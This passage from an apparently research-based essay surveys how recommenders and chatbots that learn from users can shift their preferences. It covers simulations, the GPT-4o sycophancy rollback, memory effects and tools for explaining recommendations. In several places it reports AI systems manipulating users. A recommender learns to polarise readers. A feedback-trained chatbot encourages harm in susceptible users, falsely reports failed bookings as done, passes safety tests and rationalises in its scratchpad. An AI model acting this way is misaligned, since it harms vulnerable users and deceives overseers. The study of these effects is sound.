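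None of these experiments isolates the effect of learning from the individual user. X's For You feed is personalised, but unlike the chronological feed, it also adds posts from strangers, favours popular posts (with nearly five times as many likes on average) and shows far less news. A feed with the same popular posts for everybody might have moved opinions just as much. Piccardi and colleagues applied one rule to all participants, and Liu and colleagues didn't personalise their recommendations. To measure the effect of personalisation, researchers would have to give some people a feed trained on their own behaviour and others a feed trained on a stranger's, with everything else the same.

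### Whether summaries change decisions

Researchers have studied summarisers much less, and most of that work examines the text rather than the reader. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise Amazon reviews and news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The labels differed in 26.42 per cent of cases. In 10.12 per cent of cases, the summary was noticeably more similar to the beginning of the source than to the middle.

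An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gave lower figures for both, at 21.86 and 5.94 per cent. The figures rose because the researchers later added two models. Qwen3-4B changed the label of 45.9 per cent of the news interviews and Gemma-3-27B changed 41.9 per cent, while the four models already in the study changed between 22 and 26 per cent. The more recent models were no better at preserving tone on this measure.

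But the measure is crude. One reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper objected that many texts mix praise and criticism but get only one label. A camera review that praises the lens and screen but complains about the battery might count as positive, while a fair summary listing all three points might count as neutral. The senior reviewer also rejected the assumption that every part of an interview deserves equal coverage, because if it did, there would be no point in summarising the interview.

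Alessa and colleagues also tested decisions. People were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. Tone may not explain this. In the earlier version of the paper, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, which should make people less likely to buy. Readers may have found a short, orderly summary more convincing than a rambling review, whatever its tone. The senior reviewer called the decision test a pilot, and according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, the researchers acknowledged that little was at stake for the participants. They expect stronger effects where more is at stake, as with medical documents or school admissions, but they haven't tested that.

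Other experiments, which didn't involve summaries, show that wording can affect judgement. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), participants made 2,400 judgements about whether claims were true. Rewording a claim, for example to sound more emotional or to suggest that most people agree, changed how often they accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on true ones. The effect appeared only among people who said they knew the topic well. Familiarity with a subject may therefore do little to protect readers from a summary that overstates its source.

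Language models can also remove a point of view. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Essays that took no side increased by 68.9 per cent among people who relied heavily on a model. If a summariser did the same to a colleague's warning, a manager might read a balanced account of a risk instead of advice to stop. This extrapolates from writing to summarising, but the review summaries that went from positive to neutral are consistent with it.

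Readers may not object to a language model's edits. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers 45 per cent of the time chose research abstracts that a language model had edited, compared with 27 to 28 per cent each for abstracts written entirely by people or entirely by a model. These preferences don't show whether anyone understood the research better or acted differently.

None of the summarisers in these experiments had learned from their readers. Chan and colleagues did fit summaries to individual readers, but they measured comprehension rather than decisions. So there is some evidence that a general-purpose summary can affect a purchase, but very little about whether a manager would decide differently using a briefing tool that had learned from her edits for a year than she would after reading the full reports.

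## Can a system learn to change its users in order to score better?

People who turned on X's algorithm in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment became slightly more conservative. This may have been an accident of what the feed contained, or X's training may have rewarded it. A recommender scored on engagement can raise its score by predicting people's tastes more accurately, or by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. Researchers call this second effect a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that the system's outputs helped to cause, even if nobody intended it.

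### A two-step example

Suppose a video service can show a woman two kinds of clip. Neutral clips earn 0.5 points of engagement each time. Taste-shifting clips, perhaps angry commentary on local politics, earn 0.3 the first time because she doesn't much like them, and 0.9 after that because the first one has given her a taste for them.

A system that looks one step ahead compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows the neutral clip. A system that looks two steps ahead compares 1.0 for two neutral clips with 1.2 for two taste-shifting clips, so it starts with the clip she likes less. Over ten clips, the totals are 5.0 for neutral clips and 8.4 for taste-shifting ones.

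Systems that plan ahead usually count later rewards for less than immediate ones. If the second clip's score is multiplied by γ, the taste-shifting clips win when

0.3 + 0.9γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

which is true whenever γ is above 0.5. Nothing in this sum mentions her tastes. The system only needs records showing that one sequence of clips earned more than another.

The one-step system isn't entirely safe either. It would never start changing her taste itself, but if she sees a taste-shifting clip somewhere else, it will then compare 0.9 with 0.5 and keep the change going by showing her more clips like it.

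*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version of the argument. It considers a person with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by causing the change, however much reward it loses at first.

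### Whose preferences should count?

The total of 1.2 mixes two standards, because it adds a score from before the woman's tastes changed to one from after. The two taste-shifting clips are worth 0.6 by her original tastes, which is less than the neutral pair, and 1.8 by her new tastes.

Carroll and colleagues give a starker example. Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he would later come to believe them. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and always wants to see them. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so the system's total score is positive from the third exposure onwards. Most people would side with the original Bob, but that judgement doesn't follow from the scores. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same scores can make the influence seem welcome. The scores might equally describe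 someone who dreads exercise and comes to love it.

They compare eight possible objectives for a system whose users can change. The table gives five.

| Whose judgement counts | Reason for choosing it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | She is the one living through it | Rewards the system for converting Bob |
| The person at the end | People judge better in hindsight | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
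| The person at the start | The system gains nothing by winning over her later self | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The person as she would have become without the system | Leaves room for natural change | Gives no credit for helping her improve on that |
| Every version of her that the system could bring about | No version ends up worse off than without the system | May allow the system to do nothing at all |

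Another option is to forbid any influence on preferences, which also tends to leave the system doing nothing. Designers could instead treat one set of preferences as the real one, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with the reflective part of the user, but they would have to defend that choice. The last option is to make the system ignore the future.

Judging by the user's starting preferences can also lead a system to change the user, although it sounds safest. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant serving that ambition would push him to become one, and he would be miserable and wish he had never begun.

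Carroll and colleagues doubt that any one objective will work everywhere, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having settled the question.

### Does short-sightedness solve the problem?

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that it is harder than it sounds to train a system not to look ahead, which is the obvious remedy if looking ahead causes the problem. In one of their tests, a program chooses in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to its score in the current round but takes away a whole point in the next. A program that maximises only its current-round score should defect every time, and programs trained with simple methods did.

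The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Cooperation often took over when the population was large. Each program still counted only the current round's reward, but programs that had been cooperating tended to have better scores when the outer layer compared them. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it matters because it means giving up reward now for more later, as the video service does when it shows the 0.3 clip.

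An outer layer isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the program still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so rounds of cooperation tended to follow one another, and the method attributed the higher scores to cooperation.

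The proposed remedy was to keep moving each program between separate copies of the game, so that the later benefit of its actions went to a different program. This assumes the copies don't affect one another. The remedy worked well in the small tests but failed in a simulated news recommender.

In that simulation, putting an article at the top always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top articles used the service less, so some change was certain even without the outer layer. Adding the outer layer made readers' interests move faster and further, and made the mix of readers change faster. When systems of equal accuracy were compared, though, the outer layer added to the change only among those that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly. Below that, it produced less change than ordinary training. The simulation also shows that a system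 can end up with users who are easier to please without persuading anyone, because those who are hard to please leave.

Looking only one step ahead can even encourage some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, the example in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper. A misleading headline earns a click now but reduces the reader's trust in the service later, so only a system that accounts for later visits has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored planning further ahead partly for this reason.

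### What happens when a simulated recommender plans ahead?

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a program to choose 30 political articles in a row for simulated readers, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing reader began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on either of the others. Drawing on research into social media, the researchers assumed that showing partisans an article from the opposing side raises their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 0.75.

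The program learned to use roughly the first quarter of the sequence to find out a reader's politics. It then showed left-wing readers mainly right-wing articles, although each one initially meant about 0.3 fewer clicks. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which these readers were by then more likely to open. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It couldn't shift centrists' tastes, so it kept showing them what they already liked.

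Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the manipulative strategy with a crude alternative that recommended ten articles at random and then stayed with whichever source had earned the most clicks. They find it worrying that training kept settling on the manipulative strategy even though this safer one scored about as well. The result also suggests that a platform might lose little by giving up such a strategy. The alternative would still have polarised some readers by accident, because about three of its ten random articles would come from the opposing side.

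The training method is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually. Commercial systems handle far more articles and readers and have no such guarantee, so they might miss a strategy like changing their users, even if it would improve their scores.

### Penalising changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed checking a recommender for these effects before release. The platform would use past records to train a model of how people's tastes change with what they see, then run the new recommender on simulated people. It would compare their resulting tastes with two benchmarks it considers safe: their initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed from seeing items chosen at random.

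The same benchmarks can guide training. The recommender earns points for items that suit a person's current tastes and for items that would have suited each benchmark. In the table, a higher number means a better match.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
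| Looks one step ahead, with benchmarks | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, with benchmarks | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent, but users would have got nothing from the planner's recommendations if their tastes had not changed. Adding the benchmarks fixed this but reduced the planner's engagement by 30 per cent. The paper describes that loss as slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree. The recommender that looked one step ahead pushed tastes in the same direction as the planner, but less strongly.

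These figures come from tests in which the researchers knew the exact rules by which their simulated people changed. A platform would have to rely on a learned model. When the researchers used one, it still ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it greatly overestimated the harmful one's score. Its estimate of the combined score for a planner trained without benchmarks was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A platform could therefore pick the better of two recommenders and still badly underestimate how much it changes people.

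The method also assumes that the platform knows how tastes lead to choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann's argument makes doubtful. It uses a random feed to represent life without a recommender, though random videos influence people too. Someone who discovers opera through a music service would count as a possible problem. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders. They also designed their simulated people so that changing them would raise the recommender's score, so the results can't show how often that would be true of real people.

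### Language models trained on ratings

Chatbots raise the same problem when companies train them on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and simulated users. In one setting, the simulated users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some of them gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them.

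Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage them while giving everybody else sensible advice. Treating the two groups differently earned the highest score, because encouraging everyone would have displeased 98 per cent of users and giving everyone sensible advice would have displeased the other 2 per cent. The model told the groups apart using the users' background descriptions. Some of these said that a person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the result didn't require such explicit descriptions.

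Each therapy conversation was a single exchange, so the model did not need to plan ahead. It also did not need to change what users wanted, because it found users who already rewarded bad advice. In another setting, closer to the two-clip example, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic.

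They found no reliable remedy:

- Mixing in standard safety examples assumes that good behaviour in those examples carries over to vulnerable users. In the therapy setting it barely did, even when such examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on public safety tests, so it looked safer than it was.
- Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data assumes that the second model can recognise harm. When a ticket-booking tool failed, the chatbot had learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. Filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

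Public tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the trained models. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as it had before training. A test can't trigger behaviour reserved for vulnerable users unless it includes such users.

Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. Language models simulated the users throughout, so the study shows that ratings can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often real people's ratings would.

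### The GPT-4o rollback

A milder case occurred in a commercial product in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

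OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights matter, as they do in X's score. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

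OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company published no experiment that separated the effects of these changes from the effect of the ratings. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. A trial that measures approval can't detect whether a model has become too good at winning approval. OpenAI has since said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

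### Memory and flattery

A chatbot can also become more flattering without further training, because it has information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested this with two weeks of conversations from 38 people. The increases in excessive agreement were largest when the chatbot had a profile of the user written by a model, reaching 45 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the users' past conversations didn't make OpenAI's GPT 5.1 more sycophantic, and profiles didn't make Meta's Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, possibly because it was bad at writing them.

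Memory systems usually extract short notes from past chats and add them to later prompts. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) examined the effects of memory by comparing these notes with the text of the chats themselves, on one test about science and one about morality.

| What the model received | Sycophancy, science | Sycophancy, morality |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, with the usual memory instructions | 3.9% | 31.2% |
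| Chat text, with the same memory instructions | 2.4% | 21.4% |
| Notes, with ordinary chat instructions | 3.2% | 20.0% |

The study concludes that extracting notes plays a key role, and the first two rows support that. But on the morality test, changing the instructions reduced sycophancy about as much as going back to the chat text did. The researchers suspected that notes do harm because they leave so much out, but the amount left out can't be the whole explanation, because sycophancy stayed roughly flat when the researchers varied how heavily they compressed the text.

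OpenAI said in 2025 that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a general increase. Judging by the two studies, an increase seems common but not inevitable. The studies date from 2025 and June 2026, and companies have released several new models since, so they don't show how sycophantic the newest models are when they use memory. The GPT 5.1 result suggests that a model can use personal context without becoming more agreeable.

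### Do real recommenders plan ahead?

Most recommenders predict what someone will do next, so a sceptic could accept all these simulations and still object that they describe the wrong kind of system. X's ranking, for example, adds up the predicted reactions to one post at a time. It doesn't choose posts for the man with the tomato question based on what they might make him want next month. This is a good objection to the idea that feeds in general carry out long-term plans to change people.

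In 2022 Carroll and colleagues described recommenders as traditionally short-sighted, but reported that companies were increasingly using methods that optimise long-term engagement, with YouTube and Meta among those leading the work. Some systems may therefore already plan ahead, which makes the short-sightedness of traditional recommenders a weaker reason to stop worrying.

A one-step score can also reward lasting changes, such as new follows, if its designers include them. In X's August 2026 weights, a predicted follow counts eight times as much as a predicted like. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lasting effect of X's algorithm to new follows.

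Companies may also supply the foresight themselves. Cunningham says their leaders care most about whether users keep coming back. Suppose a company tries two versions of a feed on random groups of users for several months and keeps the one with better retention. If one version does better because it changes people's tastes, the company will choose it without knowing why it did better, even though neither version plans ahead. The outer layer in Krueger and colleagues' game worked the same way. They didn't study company trials, so the comparison is only an argument, but it doesn't depend on unusual software.

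### Selected influence and side effects

A system can influence its users because training or testing favoured that influence, or as a by-product of something else, such as the popularity loops that push well-known songs further ahead. The harm to users may be identical, but the remedies differ. No longer rewarding the system for later engagement should reduce influence that training or testing favoured. It would not reduce influence that is a by-product, which a platform can find only by measuring what happens to users.

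Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a precise test of whether a system's influence on its users is a side effect or something training favoured. The test compares the system with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations have no effect on later tastes. If both would recommend exactly the same things, the influence is a side effect; otherwise, training favoured it. In the two-clip example, the taste-shifting clip would score 0.3 every time in that world, and the system that looks two steps ahead would switch to neutral clips.

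A platform can't cut that link as a simulation can, but it could train two versions of a recommender on the same records, one credited only for immediate reactions and the other for later ones as well. A difference between them would be weak evidence that the second had learned to change its users, since it might only have learned to avoid clickbait. It would be better evidence if the system showed people items it predicted they wouldn't like, and their later engagement with similar items made up for the initial loss.

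Exploration can look similar, because a recommender also has to show people unfamiliar things to find out whether they like them. But exploration should decrease as the system learns a person's tastes, and it should not concentrate on people who are easily swayed. The program in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation continued after it had identified which side a reader was on, and it did not target centrists.

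Asking a language model why it acted is not a reliable way to find out. Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models reason in a private scratchpad before it answered. There it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, although its training had rewarded only good ratings.

A researcher looking for a pattern of investment would need the platform's predictions for each item and a record of what it showed and how people responded over time. Gauthier and colleagues had only the feeds and the users' answers, so the shift they found on X fits either explanation.

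## What is hidden, and from whom?

X keeps its predictions and training records secret, but secrecy is only one obstacle to explaining a feed. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, people's lack of technical knowledge, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms.

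Companies could disclose what they keep secret, but they have some good reasons to resist. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, accept that disclosure can expose trade secrets or weaken security, and that published code might help people manipulate rankings. They also think much of the resistance comes from a wish to avoid embarrassment.

People may still lack the technical knowledge to understand a system after it has been disclosed. Those who misread X's penalty for reports had the right numbers but didn't know what the weights multiplied, which a comment in the code could explain. The unlabelled numbers in the television viewer's profile can't be explained this way, because even an expert with the full program couldn't say what they stand for.

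### Reasons in other people's records

Systems that learn from behaviour are also opaque because a person's recommendations depend partly on what other people did.

The television viewer's score of 0.48 for the restaurant documentary, for example, depended on the documentary's vector, (1, 1), which in a working system would come from everybody's viewing. Other people's viewing could therefore change her prediction even if her own record and the program stayed the same. If the documentary and the baking contest had shared nearly all their viewers, training might have given both the vector (1, 0), and her prediction would have been 0.95. If they had attracted separate audiences, the documentary's vector might have been (0, 1) and her prediction 0.

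Hu and colleagues' method splits a prediction into contributions from programmes the viewer has already watched. It would show her that the baking contest was the reason each time, but not why the contest counts for so much or so little, because that depends on what other people watched.

The same applies to a social feed. Stray and colleagues point out that a high weight on one kind of post doesn't mean a user will see many such posts, since that also depends on how many of them other people write. They conclude that people can learn little from even the core ranking code without detailed data on what users do.

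Releasing the data these systems learn from could expose the people in them, and Stray and colleagues think that even trusted researchers probably shouldn't have data about individuals. A platform can add random noise to its totals so that nobody can identify one person, but the noise may make earlier research hard to repeat. A full explanation of one user's feed would also include other people's private records.

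### Outputs with an audience of one

Each person's output is also private. Anyone can buy a newspaper and criticise its front page, but a feed or personalised briefing usually has only one reader, and nobody outside the company sees all of them.

Suppose a briefing tool leaves out 20 per cent of the items from one office and 30 per cent of those from another. A manager whose log holds ten items from each office would lose about two from the first and three from the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Across a thousand such managers, the tool would drop about 2,000 items from the first office and 3,000 from the second. That difference is too large to be chance, but no single manager sees the reports for all thousand.

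Harm to a small group is especially easy to miss. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, 98 per cent of users could have compared their conversations with the therapy chatbot and found nothing wrong.

Outsiders who depend on a company for broader data may not get it. Stray and colleagues describe a large data set that Facebook released through a partnership with academics. It arrived after delays and turned out to lack data from roughly half of Facebook's US users.

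### Who can see what

Some groups have much more access than others. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for large online platforms, lets regulators demand explanations of a recommender's design and approved researchers request unpublished data. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders with only part of a platform's code must work without its engineers, trained models or live settings.

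| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Her own feed or report, and her own clicks and edits | What the system left out, what its stored numbers about her mean, and other people's feeds |
| The author of a post or report | The item itself, and any views, likes or replies it gets | Which feeds or briefings it nearly reached, and what took its place |
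| An outside researcher | Feeds from volunteers or test accounts, and any code or data the company releases | Most people's feeds, the training data, and often the trained models and live settings |
| A regulator | What it has the legal power to demand, including explanations of the design | Problems that neither it nor the company has looked for |
| The company's engineers | Code, settings, logs and each prediction | A readable reason for each prediction |

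The engineers are by far the best placed, but they face limits too. An engineer at X could explain the tomato question's lead over the pumpkin photograph with arithmetic. Under the August weights, before any adjustments, predicted replies put the question 0.075 ahead and predicted likes put it 0.03 behind, for a net lead of 0.045.

This doesn't explain why the model predicted that the man was four times as likely to reply to the question as to the photograph. The engineer could remove the man's old replies about tomato blight from the input, run the model again and see whether the predicted probability fell. This experiment is useful, but outsiders can't run it without the trained model. It would also show only that those replies mattered, not what the model had learned from millions of other users that made them matter.

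People who work for such companies acknowledge the difficulty. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, says it is not straightforward to identify why a user got a particular recommendation, or to check what information the user's vector contains. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026), co-written by employees of the recommendation company Recombee, adds that even shallow models can behave unexpectedly on complex real-world data.

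### Shorter code, fewer readable reasons

Engineers have made their own systems harder to explain by replacing hand-written calculations with models that read a user's history directly. *Beyond Interleaving* (2026) illustrates the change with two imaginary users. User A likes everything about dogs and dislikes everything about cats, and User B does the opposite. In the older approach, engineers write code to calculate each user's rate of likes for each animal, and the model takes those rates as inputs. User A's rates are 100 per cent for dogs and 0 for cats.

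The newer kind of model receives only the sequence of items and reactions, such as dog, like, cat, dislike. Its attention mechanism then mixes part of the vector for each item into the vector for the reaction that followed:

new vector for the reaction = like + α × dog

Here α sets how much of the item goes into the mixture, and further layers mix the results again. The model can learn User A's taste this way without anyone defining "dog" as a category. The code for calculating the rates is gone, so an engineer can no longer look there to find that User A likes dogs.

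There is good evidence that nobody understood the older systems either. The X repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited has about 615,000 lines of code, mostly in Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services that exchange data. They consider reading it from the bottom up unrealistic, and say that even a complete reading would miss most of what determines users' feeds, such as thresholds and experimental settings stored elsewhere. In 2022, Stray and colleagues had already described recommenders as collections of models trained on different data rather than a single algorithm.

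The reply is right about whole systems but less convincing about their parts. Anyone can read in X's August code that a post from an unfamiliar account keeps 75 per cent of its score, and can work out how that affects the tomato question. If the ranking model had learned the same discount from data, it would not appear in the code. An engineer would have to find it by running the model on pairs of posts that differed only in whether the man followed the author. She might find that experiment easier with one model than with dozens of services, but outsiders could no longer find the discount by reading the code, which is often the most they have.

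### Splitting a vector into nameable features

Researchers have begun to look for readable structure inside these models with sparse autoencoders, a tool they had used mainly on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

user's vector ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each *w* is a number, never negative, that gives the feature's strength. A common form of training looks for directions and strengths that keep this quantity small:

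(error in rebuilding the vector)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The second term matters because a vector can hold more interests than it has numbers. Suppose a vector of two numbers holds three interests: gardening is (1, 0), football is (−0.5, 0.87) and baking is (−0.5, −0.87). A user with the vector (0.25, −0.435) could have 0.5 of gardening and 0.5 of baking. She could equally have 0.7 of each and 0.2 of football, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The strengths add up to 1 in the first account and 1.6 in the second, so training favours the first, in which she has no interest in football. This is sensible if most people have only a few possible interests, but it would be wrong about a gardener and baker who follows football a little.

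Researchers name a feature by examining the items or users for which it is strongest, often with a language model's help. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) compared features with film genres, which their recommender had never received as data. The best-matching feature for each genre had an average correlation of 0.44 with that genre, compared with 0.20 for the best-matching neuron in the original model. The correlation was 0.71 for horror but only 0.29 for crime. Other features responded to Japanese animation, to *Star Wars* films or to films from the 1980s.

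A feature that matches a genre might not affect which films are recommended, so Klenitskiy and colleagues also changed the features. Raising the science-fiction feature to 5 filled one user's list with science fiction, and lowering it to −2 removed the genre from another's. Across all users, a genre's share of the recommendations rose steadily as its feature was raised. Settings between −2 and 2 mostly reduced accuracy by less than 10 per cent, but those beyond 5 could reduce it much more.

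The features therefore do affect recommendations. It is less clear how much they contribute to ordinary ones, because a setting of 5 is higher than almost any value in the real data.

Results also vary between models. Spišák and colleagues added the same kind of tool to ELSA and MultVAE, two recommenders that learn only from who interacted with what. In ELSA, mildly boosting a feature moved recommendations towards the chosen theme while keeping them relevant to the user. For example, boosting the "Children" feature brought *Toy Story* into the list of someone who mostly watched classic Hollywood films. In MultVAE, the same way of choosing which feature to boost failed completely, and an alternative worked only partly.

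Changing almost anything inside a model will alter its output, so a convincing test of a particular change needs a comparison with arbitrary ones. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) made this comparison in *From Insight to Intervention*. They invented users who had interacted only with very popular items or only with very unpopular ones, found the features that responded differently to the two groups, and adjusted those features for real users to favour less popular items. On film data, 56.5 per cent of films then appeared at least five times across users' recommendation lists. The figure was 47.9 per cent when they applied the same adjustments to randomly chosen features, and 47.4 per cent when they added random noise to the selected features.

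A set of beer reviews gave a similar result. On Yelp restaurant data, the advantage was only about two percentage points, and at one setting the random features did slightly better. So the evidence that these particular features carry popularity is strong for two of the three data sets.

*The Vocabulary Is Already Here* (Luo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to explaining why one item beat another. Its recommender describes each product with named features taken from a language model, and divides the gap between two products' scores among those features. In one case, a box of Lego bricks scored 0.2897 higher than a set of toy construction accessories. The leading features of the two products, including one related to Lego, favoured the bricks, while the next pair of features favoured the accessories.

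They also raised a feature linked to ammunition and weapons in the histories of 332 users. Products with that feature then took up 1.365 percentage points more of the top ten places than after comparable control changes. Like the engineer's arithmetic at X, this method shows how much each feature added to the score, but not why the user's history led the model to predict that feature.

Critics doubt that sparse autoencoders find real structure. Kozaczuk and colleagues cite work on language models in which versions with fixed random directions performed as well as fully trained ones. They tested a closely related version, with nearly fixed directions, on 100,000 simulated shoppers with known mixtures of 75 interests. It performed as well as the trained one only when the list of features was many times longer than the vector. They didn't repeat the comparison on real data.

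In another test on the invented shoppers, using vectors from a transformer, the trained version recovered 73 of the 75 interests. It was less accurate about individual shoppers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its estimates of each shopper's mix of interests averaged 0.58, when the best possible score for any method of its general type was 0.78. A list of features may therefore show what a system records about its users in general more reliably than what it has recorded about a particular user.

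None of these experiments took place on a working platform, and Kozaczuk and colleagues didn't test whether changing their features would alter anyone's recommendations. The tools require access to the model or its vectors, so a user or an outside researcher can't apply them to a commercial feed without the company's help.

They could also make those vectors more dangerous to hold. Kozaczuk and colleagues used named features to search the vectors of real shoppers for people who had recently had a child or moved house, then checked the results against the shoppers' survey answers. The top-ranked shoppers were on average 5.3 times as likely as shoppers in general to have reported the event. An auditor could use such a search to find out whether a system records new parents, so that engineers could remove that feature, but a marketer with the same access could use it to find the parents.

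## Can the system explain a choice, and can the user correct it?

A line such as "Because you watched the baking contest" under a recommended documentary explains one choice to a user, who can't run a sparse autoencoder on her own feed. Knowing that X's August weights count a reply as much as ten likes helps someone understand the feed in general, but it doesn't explain why the man who replies to gardening posts saw the tomato question that evening.

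The line about the baking contest is plausible because she watched the contest and both programmes are about food. It is faithful only if the contest caused the recommendation, which she can't tell from the line itself.

### Testing "because you watched"

One test is to delete the contest from her history, run the recommender again and see whether the documentary stays on her list. If it does, the recommendation didn't depend on the contest alone.

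*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation as a minimal set of the user's own actions that, if removed, would change the recommendation to a different item. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It includes nobody else's behaviour. Some earlier methods disregarded other people's privacy by tracing paths from one user to another through shared items.

Finding the smallest set of actions is difficult because a user with only 20 recorded actions has more than a million possible sets. PRINCE does this efficiently for recommenders based on networks of users and items. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (2021) extends the idea to neural networks by first sorting a user's actions by their estimated influence on the prediction.

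The result can also depend on how researchers run the test. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) requires retraining the model without the deleted items. This is stricter than changing one user's input, because her viewing also helped shape the programmes' vectors. The paper also allows the system to recommend the deleted items again. In the baking example, the contest would be an excellent match for her and might push the documentary off a short list by becoming available.

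### When several actions each suffice

Suppose the viewer has watched three baking contests once each, all with the vector (1, 0), and the restaurant documentary is the best match among the programmes she hasn't seen. Now delete the contests one by one, treating each deleted contest as unwatched but not allowing the service to recommend it. With the item vectors held fixed, Hu and colleagues' formula gives these predictions:

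| Contests left in her history | Predicted preference for the documentary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0 |

The documentary keeps nearly all of its score until the last of the three contests is removed from the viewing history. Then every programme scores 0, and the service has to fall back on something else, such as popularity. Any one of the contests would have been enough to produce the recommendation, so "Because you watched contest A" fails the test, as would the same line about contest B or C. The counterfactual explanation is all three contests together.

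The documentary's lead may instead be so small that it depends on both a baking contest and a restaurant quiz, and deleting either one removes that lead. There are then two correct explanations, each naming one programme, and a service that shows only one of them gives the user an incomplete explanation.

A viewer who is tired of restaurant documentaries might try to correct their feed by deleting contest A because the service named it in its explanation. If nothing changes, the viewer may conclude that deleting things doesn't work.

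### Whether explanations match the causes

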